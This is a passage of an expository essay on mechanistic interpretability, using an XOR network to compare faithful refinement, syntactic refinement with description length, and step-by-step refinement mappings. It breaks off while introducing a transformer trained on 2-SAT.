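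The algorithms A1, A2 and A3 therefore all pass. We can check A1 by changing the translation so that an input gives 1 when "p and not q" is true. For A2 the condition is "r or s", and for A3 it is "t = 1". Since each produces the XOR table, the stricter criterion gives no more reason to choose between them than ordinary refinement did.

Other mechanisms are also faithful refinements of H₄. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse builds an XOR network from units that output either 0 or 1. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, and the other detects whether both are. These are exactly A1's p and q, whereas h1 in the network above takes three different values. Grosse also describes a general recipe for any function of binary inputs, with one hidden unit for each possible combination of inputs. For XOR this would take four hidden units, and the network would in effect be a lookup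 table.

The test doesn't involve the trained network. A theory of A2 is a faithful refinement of XOR even if the trained network computes neither r nor s. So when a specification fixes every output, showing that an account is a faithful refinement establishes only that it gives the right outputs, and isn't evidence that the network works as the account describes.

The criterion did distinguish between mechanisms in the pipeline example, where it ruled out an implementation with a feedback loop. This was possible because a dataflow diagram can describe connections inside the system, whereas an input-output specification can describe only its inputs and outputs.

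Training leaves the same freedom. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the chapter of Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook that presents this XOR network, explains that training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what each hidden layer should do. The learning algorithm has to work that out, and there are several equivalent solutions to XOR that it could find. (The chapter's solution has neat whole-number weights because somebody chose them by hand. Training would usually produce something messier.)

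Even a definition that refers to the network can allow many accounts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and reproduces the circuit's output on a task to within a chosen error. Choosing different variables gives different interpretations of the same circuit, and the circuit is also a trivial interpretation of itself.

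H₄ is complete because its language can express so little. If a specification can also express facts about the structure of its inputs, fixing every output may not make it complete. Riemenschneider warns that there may be no reasonable list of axioms that settles every sentence about a data type such as syntax trees. He later takes the theory to be everything true of the intended structure, which makes the specification complete again.

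### A specification that leaves an output open

Deleting only the axiom Gives(11, 0) leaves a theory, H₃, that still requires input 11 to give exactly one output but doesn't determine which. H₃ therefore allows two tables, XOR and inclusive or (which gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1). The sentence "11 gives 0" is what Riemenschneider calls a truth value gap, since H₃ contains neither this sentence nor its negation.

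The network's theory L₄ allows only the XOR table. H₃ also allows this table, so the network still refines the specification. But L₄ implies that input 11 gives output 0, which H₃ does not imply, so the refinement adds a fact and isn't faithful.

A different network wouldn't help. One that gave 1 on input 11 would add the opposite fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions, so the full theory of a network settles every question about its outputs, whether or not the specification does. Suppose that L is such a theory and refines a specification H under a standard translation I. If the refinement is faithful, then H must be complete:

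1. Take any sentence F in the specification's language. L settles every such question after translation, so it contains either I(F) or "not I(F)".
2. The translation preserves "not", so "not I(F)" is the same as I(not F).
3. The refinement is faithful, so if L contains I(F), H contains F, and if L contains I(not F), H contains "not F".

Since F was arbitrary, H settles every sentence in its language. Together with Riemenschneider's result, this means that the full theory of a deterministic network that refines a specification is faithful to it exactly when the specification is complete. How the network works doesn't affect whether the refinement is faithful.

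Randomness can affect whether a mechanistic account is a faithful refinement. Language models usually choose each word by drawing from a list of probabilities. Similarly, a system might answer "return a prime divisor of 30" by drawing at random from 2, 3 and 5. A theory that describes this system but not the result of the draw leaves the output exactly as open as the specification does, so it can be a faithful refinement. The probabilities are added structure, because the specification has no way to state them. A system that only ever returned 2 or 3 would fail, because its theory would imply that 5 never comes out. It seems strange to reject a program for this reason when its answers are always correct.

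A worse problem for interpretability may be that the facts an account adds to the specification are often what researchers want to learn. Suppose the specification is training data containing only the inputs 00, 01 and 10. The network's answer on 11 then shows how it generalises to an unseen input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation of a network should mainly explain generalisation. But any full account of why the network gives 0 on 11 implies that it does give 0. The training data doesn't imply this, so the account isn't faithful to it. I think this is a reason not to demand faithfulness when the specification is only a list of examples, rather than a flaw in the account.

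Knowing a network's outputs on the inputs a specification covers also does not make it easy to guess its outputs on nearby inputs that the specification leaves open. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single content word with a synonym and found that GPT-2, an older language model, changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. If a specification covers the original sentence but not the reworded one, a mechanistic account that correctly implies the prediction for the reworded sentence adds a useful fact.

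### An account that leaves the same output open

A partial account can avoid the added fact. The theory L₃ keeps the equation for h1 on all four inputs and replaces the general equation for h2 with h2's values on 00, 01 and 10, which are all 0. Everything in L₃ is true of the network, but it doesn't include the value of h2 on 11.

On input 11, h1 is 2, so h1 − 2·h2 equals 2 − 2·h2. The output is 1 if h2 is below 0.75 and 0 otherwise. L₃ allows both cases; for example, h2 = 1 gives the XOR table and h2 = 0 gives inclusive or. L₃ therefore allows the same two tables as H₃, and it is a faithful refinement of H₃ even though L₄ isn't.

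| | L₄, the full account | L₃, which leaves 11 open |
|---|---|---|
| H₄, the full XOR specification | Faithful refinement | Not a refinement, because it doesn't imply that 11 gives 0 |
| H₃, which leaves 11 open | Refinement, but not faithful, because it adds that 11 gives 0 | Faithful refinement |

An account is faithful only if it settles exactly the questions that the specification settles. L₃ is faithful because it omits a single number, but it must also omit the general equation for h2, from which that number could be calculated. An account that gives all of this network's weights therefore can't be faithful to H₃. Even adding the vaguer claim that h2 is above 0.75 on 11 would make L₃ unfaithful.

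Published accounts often have a limited scope as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, and Ladner and Althoff's guarantees cover a set of variations on one sentence. An account that makes no claims beyond such a set leaves outputs open, as L₃ does. It could therefore be faithful to a specification that settles outputs only for the same inputs.

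Gauderis and colleagues allow for another kind of gap, where an interpretation doesn't explain every component of the network. This gap makes the interpretation unfaithful only if the interpretation no longer implies an output that the specification requires.

An easier way to stop L₄ from adding a fact is to remove the name 11 from the specification's language. The specification then has three inputs and is complete. The network's answer on (1,1) hasn't changed, but the specification's language can no longer express it, and the translation no longer includes that pair in its range. The answer becomes added structure, and L₄ is a faithful refinement. The network's response to (0.4, 0.4) is added structure in all these examples, since none of the specifications has a name for that input.

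For most practical purposes, "the output on 11 may be either" and "11 is outside the specification" require the same thing of the network, but L₄ is faithful under only one of these wordings. The result depends on the choice of vocabulary, as it does for the messages of the two-phase commit protocol. Anyone reporting that a mechanistic account is a faithful refinement should therefore state which inputs the specification's language includes.

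### Silence as permission and silence as denial

These difficulties come from how one interprets the cases a specification leaves open. Ordinary refinement allows any output in those cases, so the network refines H₃ whichever output it gives on 11.

The completeness assumption treats any statement missing from the specification as false. H₃ contains neither "11 gives 0" nor "11 gives 1", so both are false under this assumption. But H₃ also requires 11 to give exactly one of these outputs, which is a contradiction. Dropping the rule that every input gives an output would make the specification consistent, but it would then imply that 11 gives no output. No network could satisfy that, because a network computes an output for every input it can accept.

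An error code or a refusal to answer is also an output. If the designers want the network to return one on input 11, they can name it and add a fourth row to the table, which makes the specification complete again.

Riemenschneider suggests that his later reading, in which a specification depicts a single structure, also suits behavioural specifications. This reading runs into the same trouble if we apply it naively to H₃, because the structure that the three remaining rows depict has no output for the input 11, so no network matches it. To avoid this, we have to read H₃, like the transaction standard, as describing a class of structures, in this case two.

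Connections are different because two components don't have to be connected. If a diagram doesn't show a connection, an engineer can always comply by not building it. Ruling out every connection the diagram doesn't show doesn't produce a contradiction either, provided the ones shown are enough for the system to work.

Consider a second XOR network, which has only the hidden unit h2 and computes its output as x + y − 2·h2. On the four inputs this gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as before. But here the inputs also connect directly to the output, whereas in the original network all information passes through the hidden units. Suppose a diagram of the original network shows only its own connections. An engineer might rely on this to monitor the hidden units, expecting to see everything that affects the output. In the second network some of the information would bypass them. Reading silence as denial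 rules out the second network, while reading it as permission doesn't. (Diagrams of circuits in language models raise the same question.)

The SRI group limited their criterion in a way that fits this difference. In their 1995 paper, which Riemenschneider (1998) reprints in *Composing Megamodules and Megaprograms*, they include the meaning of connectors in an architecture but not the meaning of components, so the architecture does not describe what a component computes. Requiring that a network add no facts about its outputs therefore extends the criterion beyond its intended use.

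A specification that covers both outputs and connections can treat them differently. The lower level must keep every fact in the specification and may add others, except facts about connections. The specification can then leave open which of the permitted outputs the network produces, while still ruling out extra connections. This seems to me the most sensible way to apply the criterion to networks, although it requires specifications that have terms for what happens inside the network.

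### Sorting a mechanistic claim

Given a specification, a translation and a mechanistic account, one can sort any claim in the account as follows:

1. Look for a sentence F in the specification's language whose translation is equivalent to the claim. In judging this, use only the definitions in the translation and none of the account's other claims.
2. If there is such an F and it follows from the specification, the claim is a consequence of the specification. If F doesn't follow, the claim is an added fact. (If the specification contains "not F", the account also fails ordinary refinement.)
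3. If there is no such F, the claim is added structure.
4. Finally, combine the claim with the rest of the account and check whether they jointly imply any translated sentence that doesn't follow from the specification. Any such sentence is an added fact, even if every claim behind it is added structure.

For specifications as small as H₄ and H₃, all of this can be done by checking the 16 tables. For larger ones, the last step is the hardest because it requires proving that nothing new follows, the same problem that led the SRI group to build a library of patterns.

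Here are the results for four true claims about the XOR network:

| Claim | Against H₄ | Against H₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two input bits never changes the output | Consequence | Consequence |
| Input 11 gives 0 | Consequence | Added fact |
| h1 and h2 have the same values on 01 as on 10 | Added structure | Added structure |
| h2 is 1 on 11 | Added structure | Added structure, but it helps to imply an added fact |

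The claim about swapping bits means only that 01 and 10 give the same output, and both specifications already require that output to be 1. A researcher who established this by studying the weights would confirm that the network meets this part of the specification, but would learn nothing about its mechanism.

The claim that 11 gives 0 changes category although nothing about the network has changed. H₄ contains it, and H₃ leaves it open.

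On both 01 and 10, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes this as collapsing two inputs into a single point, which lets the output unit separate the two classes with a straight line. We can't state this collapse in either specification, because neither includes a term for a hidden unit. With the translation, the collapse implies that 01 and 10 give the same output, which we already knew, so it adds structure but no new fact about behaviour.

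The claim that h2 is 1 on 11 is also about a hidden unit, so it is added structure. But together with the claim that h1 is 2 on 11, it implies that the network outputs 0 on 11. That is an added fact relative to H₃, though not relative to H₄. An account can therefore add a fact about outputs even if none of its claims mentions them, so one has to check the account as a whole as well as each claim.

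## Refining a network's description without changing its behaviour

The faithful-refinement criterion compares an account of a network with a specification. Researchers often have no specification beyond the training data, but they have the network and a diagram that divides it into layers and units. They can redraw the diagram with different parts to look for a version that is easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues define when such a redrawing is correct and when it is an improvement. Their paper is theoretical, with a small worked numerical example but no experiments.

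### Diagrams and the functions of their parts

The definitions come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. In a string diagram, boxes stand for processes and wires stand for what passes between them. The diagram is the syntax of a model, which names its parts and shows how they connect. The semantics specifies what each wire carries and what each box does. In a neural network, each wire carries one or more real numbers and each box computes a function. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) draw many other models in the same way, including decision trees, causal models and quantum circuits, by letting the boxes stand for other kinds of process.

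Let m(f) be the function that box f computes. The map m must preserve structure, which means that if box g takes its input from box f, the two together compute m(g) ∘ m(f). The functions of the boxes therefore determine the function of the whole diagram. Category theorists call such a map a functor.

The XOR network needs only two boxes. Hidden takes x and y and produces h1 and h2, and Output takes h1 and h2 and produces h1 − 2·h2. We can leave the threshold that turns this number into a bit outside the diagram.

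### Replacing one diagram with another

A syntactic refinement is a second structure-preserving map, R, from the network's given diagram D to a new diagram D′. It replaces each box of D with a box or a small diagram, and connects the replacements as D connects the originals. If m′ gives the functions of the new parts, the exact definition requires m(f) = m′(R(f)) for every box f. Gauderis and colleagues compare this to making a program faster without changing what it computes, but here the aim is to make the network easier to understand.

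For example, R keeps Hidden unchanged and splits Output into two boxes. Double takes h2 and produces c = 2·h2, and Subtract takes h1 and c and produces h1 − c.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | c | h1 − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is still XOR. The split also satisfies the definition, which covers more than these four rows, because h1 − c equals h1 − 2·h2 for any numbers h1 and h2. For example, both diagrams give 0.8 on the input (0.4, 0.4). The new variable c is a correction that applies only when both inputs are 1. It is added structure relative to the original diagram, which has no wire for it.

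The network was the lowest level in the earlier sections, but here its given diagram is the higher level. Gauderis and colleagues relate their definition to a strict form of abstraction in Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), in which every higher-level part equals some diagram of lower-level parts. One of Lorenz and Tull's examples is a causal model whose mechanisms a designer implements one by one as neural networks.

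### Allowing a small error

Exact equality is too strict a requirement for most interpretability methods, so Gauderis and colleagues also give a relaxed version. It requires only that the functions computed by the two whole diagrams differ by at most a tolerance ε under a chosen distance d, so that d(m(D), m′(D′)) ≤ ε.

The relaxed definition allows an error of up to ε, and it applies only to the whole diagram, whereas the exact definition applies to every box. The two definitions therefore differ even when ε is 0.

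The second XOR network from the previous section, which computes x + y − 2·h2 without h1, is an example. Let R replace Hidden with a diagram that computes h2 and passes x and y through unchanged, and replace Output with a box that computes x + y − 2·h2. The new diagram gives the same output as the original whenever x + y is at least 0, which covers all four XOR inputs. If we measure d on those inputs, it is 0, so the relaxed definition accepts the new diagram. The exact definition rejects it because nothing in the replacement for Hidden computes h1.

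The choice of inputs also matters, because a distance measured only on familiar inputs is a poor guide to the distance on others. In a short summary of the work for researchers in computational creativity, Gauderis and colleagues argue that an explanation of a creative system must hold outside the distribution of examples that inspired the system, since creativity depends on generalising beyond them.

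### Existing methods as refinements

Gauderis and colleagues sort existing interpretability methods by how closely the new diagram must follow the network's own. Their classification has five levels:

| Method | What has to match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output | Nothing, as there is no new diagram | Differences in mechanism between networks that compute the same function |
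| Analysis of attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions | Everything, as the diagram stays the same | Units of computation that cross the boundaries of a head or lie inside one |
| Transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with one that uses a few active features | Each part, within ε | Regularities that span several parts |
| Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a given prompt | Only the whole, within ε | Which part of the network, if any, a feature belongs to |
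| Weight-sparse transformers, trained with most of their weights at zero | Nothing, as there is no original network | Any existing network, because the method explains a new one |

The classification covers what each method requires but includes no measurements of ε, so we can't use it to judge how good a match any particular transcoder or graph is.

Attribution graphs show that matching a network's overall behaviour can be weak evidence for a mechanistic account. *Circuit Tracing* applies them to an 18-layer language model. The method first builds a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the multi-layer perceptrons, the feedforward parts of a transformer. The transcoder reads the input to one layer and predicts outputs for that layer and all later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions of the replacement model.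 The full version uses the transcoder's predictions unchanged, while the local version adds back their errors, which preserves the original outputs.

The local version therefore meets the relaxed condition with ε = 0 on the prompt in question, however poor the transcoder is, because the added error supplies whatever the features fail to reproduce. Nobody has explained that error, so an attribution graph with a large error term is a correct refinement but a bad explanation.

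Weight-sparse transformers fit the scheme least well, as already noted in the classification. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares sparse and dense models of similar pretraining loss, and finds that the smallest circuits for a set of simple tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse ones. Because the networks were trained separately, this doesn't show that anyone can describe the dense network that compactly. The paper also tries to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one and with "bridges", linear maps that convert between their internal representations, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. Unlike training a sparse model alone, a bridge gives a researcher some reason to think that the sparse model's parts correspond to parts of the dense one.

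### Explaining every part

A refinement relates two diagrams, neither of which has to be meaningful to a person. Gauderis and colleagues therefore define an interpretation separately. One map, I_S, takes the parts of the diagram to human-readable terms, and another, I_C, takes functions to the same terms. The two maps must agree, meaning that I_S(f) = I_C(m(f)) for every part f. If someone labels a box "edge detector" because of its position in the diagram, I_C must assign the same label to the function the box computes.

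Agreement is easy to achieve with an uninformative explanation such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every box. Gauderis and colleagues exclude such explanations by adding a condition they call compositional faithfulness, which requires that one can reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, exactly or to within ε. For the Output box, "subtract twice the second input from the first" meets this condition.

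The relaxed condition on a refinement concerns only the behaviour of the whole, whereas compositional faithfulness applies to every part that the explanation covers. Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstruction is exact, but if it only has to be within a tolerance, the errors can grow as they pass through the diagram. If the tolerance is 0.15 for each number in the XOR network, a reconstruction might give h1 as 2.15 instead of 2 and h2 as 0.85 instead of 1 on the input (1,1). Then h1 − 2·h2 is 0.45, and a further error of 0.15 in Output makes it 0.6, which counts as 1 instead of the correct 0, even though every part is within tolerance.

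### Counting bits

Many diagrams compute the same function, but most of them don't help a reader. Gauderis and colleagues choose between them using the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Here the data is the network's function and the model is the explanation. Since researchers know the function exactly, they can set the largest error they will accept and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

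The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to measure, so the paper substitutes the compositional description length, which adds up three costs:

- the wiring, or the cost of describing the diagram's boxes and wires
- the parts, or the cost of describing the function of each box
- the interpretation, or the cost of describing how these functions correspond to human concepts

The first two make up the representation complexity, and a refinement is compressive if it doesn't increase that complexity. Splitting a large box usually makes the parts simpler and the wiring more complex.

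The worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. The features arrive on three wires, which carry 8, 24 and 32 of them. The first two wires lead into a bottleneck, which outputs four numbers. An animal head receives these four numbers, and a colour head receives them along with the 32 remaining features. The refinement removes the wire from the bottleneck to the colour head. This leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged only if all eight weights on that wire are zero, in which case the colour scores didn't depend on the bottleneck even though the diagram connected them.

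The table below gives the sizes in bits, counting 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight. The last row is not in the paper.

| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| The original diagram | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The refined diagram | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| The refined diagram with the bottleneck and animal head merged | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

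The refinement saves 80 bits, 64 from the weights and 16 from the wire. After the refinement, the bottleneck feeds only the animal head. Both are linear, so a single matrix of 2 × 32 weights can replace them, which saves another 608 bits. The merged diagram gives the same outputs on every input, so it passes the relaxed definition, but no part of it computes the bottleneck's four numbers. The relaxed definition requires only the whole to match, so the shortest description can leave out a step that the network takes, whereas the exact definition prevents this.

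Splitting the XOR network's Output box has the opposite problem, since the refinement is exact but not compressive. If we count bits as before and assign none to ReLU, the original diagram takes 176 bits, for a total of seven boxes and wires and eight numbers. The version with Double and Subtract takes 216 bits, for a total of nine boxes and wires and nine numbers. Even so, the correction c may well help a reader.

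### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.3 of the paper states that the compositional description length is never less than the shortest description of the explanation of the whole network. The proof has two steps:

1. The explanation of the whole is I_C applied to the network's function. To describe the result of applying a map to something, it is enough to describe the map and the thing.
2. To describe the network's function, it is enough to describe its parts and their wiring.

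The sum of these terms is the compositional description length. Researchers can partly compute this sum, so they can lower it instead of a quantity they can't compute at all.

Lowering the upper bound doesn't lower the quantity it bounds here, though. An exact refinement leaves the network's function unchanged. If I_C doesn't change either, as the paper assumes when it compares two diagrams, the explanation of the whole and its shortest description also stay the same. Only the description of that explanation in terms of the parts gets shorter. This can still be useful, because people understand a large system through its parts, but the theorem doesn't show that one decomposition is more understandable than another.

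The paper's parsimony criterion, which adds a representation term to an interpretation term, addresses this more directly. By definition, a compressive refinement reduces the total exactly when it lowers the representation term by at least as much as it raises the interpretation term. The hard part is measuring the interpretation term. Gauderis and colleagues point out that this is unnecessary if descriptions with shorter codes are never harder to interpret, because every compressive refinement then reduces the total. They say that their own 8-bit and 16-bit values for interpretation don't satisfy this condition.

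Some evidence suggests that short descriptions and understandable ones tend to go together. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) used description length to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few features at a time. On images of handwritten digits, the best features by this measure represented significant line segments. Features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments did worse. A person asked to describe how digits are drawn would probably choose line segments too.

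*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. It tests a weight-sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, as a control. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanations, which is not true of the dense models. A network with mostly zero weights also has a shorter description, so we would expect this result if compression helps interpretation. Neither study shows that compression always helps, which the guarantee requires.

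### How this differs from faithful refinement

The SRI group's criterion starts with a statement of what a system should be like, whereas a syntactic refinement starts with the network's own diagram. If training had produced a network that computed inclusive or when the designers wanted XOR, its diagram would still have exact refinements, and they would preserve the mistake.

A specification can take the place of the network if it fixes every output. Tull and colleagues treat a function as a diagram with one box. Any diagram that has the same inputs and outputs and computes the function is a refinement of it. If the function is XOR, then A1, A2 and A3 are all refinements of it, and they all passed the logical criterion too. But the specification H₃ cannot be drawn as a one-box diagram, because it leaves the output for 11 open and each box stands for one definite function.

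Preserving behaviour therefore doesn't rule out added facts. The XOR network already adds a fact to H₃, that 11 gives 0, and every exact refinement of the network includes it. Tull and colleagues call some refinements "faithful", but they mean only that different variables in the old diagram correspond to different variables in the new one.

The exact definition comes closer to the SRI group's aims in how it treats connections. A box's replacement can read only the wires the box read, so a refinement can't open a new route between two old parts. In the original XOR diagram, everything that affects the output passes through h1 and h2, and this stays true in every exact refinement. The relaxed definition doesn't guarantee this, since it allows the network in which x and y bypass the hidden units. If the original diagram is supposed to show every connection, that bypass is an added fact.

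An exact refinement can also remove a connection, as the classifier example does. The SRI group's first condition rules this out, because it requires the lower level to keep every connection in the higher-level diagram. Allowing removal makes sense for a trained network. Nobody designed the connection from the bottleneck to the colour head to be used, and finding that it carries nothing tells us something about the mechanism.

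Description length provides a way to rank accounts that are equally good under the logical criterion. A lookup table for XOR meets that criterion as well as A1 does. A table for 20 binary inputs would need over a million entries, so counting bits would usually favour a compact algorithm if there is one. For XOR itself, the table is shorter than the network. Its one box, three wires and four entries take 96 bits by the paper's bit counts, against 176 for the network. The ranking is therefore useful only if accounts must also match the network's internal steps, because being shorter does not by itself make an account more likely to be the one the network implements.

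The ranking also depends on how many bits each box or wire adds to the description. Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants in their example matter less than the direction of the inequality. That holds for removing the unused wire, which saves bits whenever a wire adds any, but not for choosing between one box and several. If each box or wire added 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would take fewer bits than the refined diagram. Someone has to choose these bit counts, along with the tolerance, the distance and the inputs on which to measure it. The effort of interpretation is even harder to settle, since it depends on what the reader already knows, and the paper gives no procedure for measuring it.

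## Matching a network's internal steps to an algorithm

To test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, a researcher must specify which algorithm state each network state represents, then check that the network's steps match the algorithm's. For programs, a correspondence that passes this check is called a refinement mapping.

### Following two descriptions step by step

Lamport (2019), in *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, uses the example of a queue of numbers. In the abstract version, Put adds a number to the end of the queue and Get removes the number at the front. The detailed version has two queues. Put adds to the rear queue, Get removes from the front queue, and a third operation, Move, takes the first number in the rear queue and adds it to the end of the front queue. The refinement mapping joins the two queues, front one first:

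| Operation | Front queue | Rear queue | Abstract queue under the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | empty |
| Put 7 | empty | 7 | 7 |
| Put 2 | empty | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Move | 7 | 2 | 7, 2 |
| Get | empty | 2 | 2 |

The last column is always a correct abstract queue. Move has no counterpart in the abstract version, so it leaves the abstract queue unchanged.

Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, reduce the check to conditions on states and single steps:

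- Every starting state of the lower level maps to a starting state of the higher level.
- Whenever the lower level can go from one state to another, the higher level can go from the first mapped state to the second, unless the two mapped states are the same.

(A third condition covers requirements that something must eventually happen.) Wayne compares this to a game in which every move at the lower level needs an equivalent move at the higher level. If every move has one, every complete run of the lower level maps to an allowed run of the higher level, so there is no need to reason about whole runs.

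The second condition has to hold only for states the lower level can reach. In the XOR network, for instance, h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 never occur together on the four inputs, so it doesn't matter what a mapping does with that combination. The starting state of a feedforward network is its input, and each layer is one step.

### Some suitable values or particular ones

Users see the Put and Get operations but not the queue itself, so Lamport hides the queue with an existential quantifier ("there is"). A run satisfies the specification if there is some sequence of values for the queue that, together with the visible operations, obeys the rules. The specification doesn't determine what these values are or where a system should store them. A system refines the specification by behaving as if it had such a queue.

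A refinement mapping is one way to prove that suitable values exist, but they can exist without one. Lamport gives the example of a program that reads integers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The specification keeps a hidden list of all the integers, while the implementation keeps only their sum and count. After reading 3 and 5, the implementation has a sum of 8 and a count of 2, the same as after reading 4 and 4. No function of the sum and count can return the list (3, 5) in one case and (4, 4) in the other, so there is no refinement mapping. The implementation is still a refinement, because a suitable list exists for every run.

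To prove this, Lamport adds a history variable to the implementation, which records each input but has no effect on the outputs. The mapping can then read the list from this record. Missing historical information is one of three reasons that Abadi and Lamport give for the lack of a mapping. They prove that, under three assumptions about the specifications, one can always obtain a mapping by adding auxiliary variables like this to the lower level. (In a branching-time version of the theory, which also considers the choices open to a system at each moment, Manolios proves that a map always exists if one system refines another.)

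Adding a history variable is a legitimate way to check whether a program's outputs are correct, but it would defeat the purpose in interpretability. The claim that a network stores a list of its inputs is about the network's activations. If a researcher kept a separate record of the inputs and found the list there, the claim would appear true of any network.

Ordinary refinement with hidden variables requires only that every run has some values for those variables that satisfy the algorithm's rules, and the way they are chosen can differ from run to run. A mechanistic account requires a single map that gives the right values on every run, using only a named part of the network. A refinement mapping in Lamport and Merz's sense can also use the visible variables, so for XOR it could compute any intermediate value directly from x and y without using the hidden units.

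### Reading the XOR algorithms off the hidden layer

All three XOR algorithms give the right outputs, so the network refines each of them if their intermediate variables are hidden. We now check which of these variables are present in the hidden layer. The table lists the values each algorithm needs and, for A1 and A3, a formula that computes them from h1 and h2.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | A1: p = h1 − h2 | A1: q = h2 | A3: t = h1 | A2 needs (r, s) |
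|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (0, 0) |

The formulas for p, q and t give the correct value in every row, so A1 and A3 can both be read off the hidden layer. Their last steps also agree with the network. For A1, p − q equals h1 − 2·h2, which is the network's output.

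The values of r and s in A2 can't be computed from the hidden layer. The inputs 01 and 10 both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, but A2 needs r = 0 and s = 1 for 01, and r = 1 and s = 0 for 10. No function of h1 and h2 can return both pairs of values. The averaging program has the same problem, since h1 is the sum of the two bits and doesn't record which one was 1.

The result is different for the second XOR network, which computes x + y − 2·h2 and passes x and y on to its last step alongside h2. We can define r = x − h2 and s = y − h2, which gives the right values on all four inputs, and the output is exactly r + s. So A2 is a good account of this network, although both networks behave the same way on these inputs.

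Matching the internal steps has ruled out one algorithm for the original network but left two, A1 and A3. They divide the same information differently, since t = p + q. Each can be recovered from the other on these inputs, so a mapping alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Four axioms for an approximate match

Requiring an exact mapping is usually unrealistic for a trained network of any substantial size. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that allow a proportion of failures. The axioms require an abstraction map, which takes the network's activations to a state of the algorithm, and a concretisation map, which takes a state of the algorithm back to activations that the network can continue from. A refinement mapping only goes from the network to the algorithm.

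Suppose the network f has n components and the algorithm has n steps, g₁ to gₙ. Let uᵢ(x) be the network's state after its first i components on input x, and vᵢ(x) the algorithm's state after its first i steps. Let αᵢ and γᵢ be the abstraction and concretisation maps after step i. The algorithm starts from α₀(x), the input expressed in the algorithm's terms. Let restᵢ be the part of the network after component i.

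Each of the following equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, for every i from 1 to n, when x comes from a chosen distribution:

| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(uᵢ(x)) = vᵢ(x) |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(uᵢ(x)) = gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(uᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | f(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(vᵢ(x))) |
| Component replaceability | f(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(uᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

The equivalence axioms require the algorithm's internal states to match the network's. Prefix equivalence compares the states after the algorithm has run on its own from the input for i steps. Component equivalence starts the algorithm's i-th step from the network's actual state before component i, so earlier steps can't cause a mismatch. The replaceability axioms require the network's final output to stay the same when the algorithm's state replaces the network's and the rest of the network runs from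 there.

Component equivalence is close to the step condition on a refinement mapping. If it holds without exception, prefix equivalence follows, because the two descriptions agree at the start and each step preserves that agreement. Testing both is necessary only when component equivalence sometimes fails.

When the four XOR inputs are equally likely, A1 satisfies every axiom with ε = 0. Its concretisation map sets h1 = p + q and h2 = q. A2 fails both equivalence axioms at the hidden layer on at least one of the four inputs, because 01 and 10 produce the same hidden state and the abstraction map can assign only one pair (r, s) to it.

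Yet A2 passes both replaceability axioms perfectly. Its concretisation map can turn (0, 0) into h1 = h2 = 0, and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) into h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The output unit then produces the correct outputs, 0, 1, 1 and 0. On input 11 the map replaces the network's own hidden values, 2 and 1, with two zeros, but both pairs lead to the output 0. So an algorithm can replace part of a network without changing any answer, even if the algorithm's variables aren't in the network.

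### A transformer that checks satisfiability

Palumbo and colleagues apply the axioms to a transformer they trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 assignments to consider.

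The transformer has two layers, or blocks, each with an attention stage followed by a multi-layer perceptron. The researchers trained it on 60% of a set of two million formulas, half of them satisfiable, and it answered correctly on 99.76% of the rest. They then used a separate set of 200,000 formulas to develop and test a mechanistic account.

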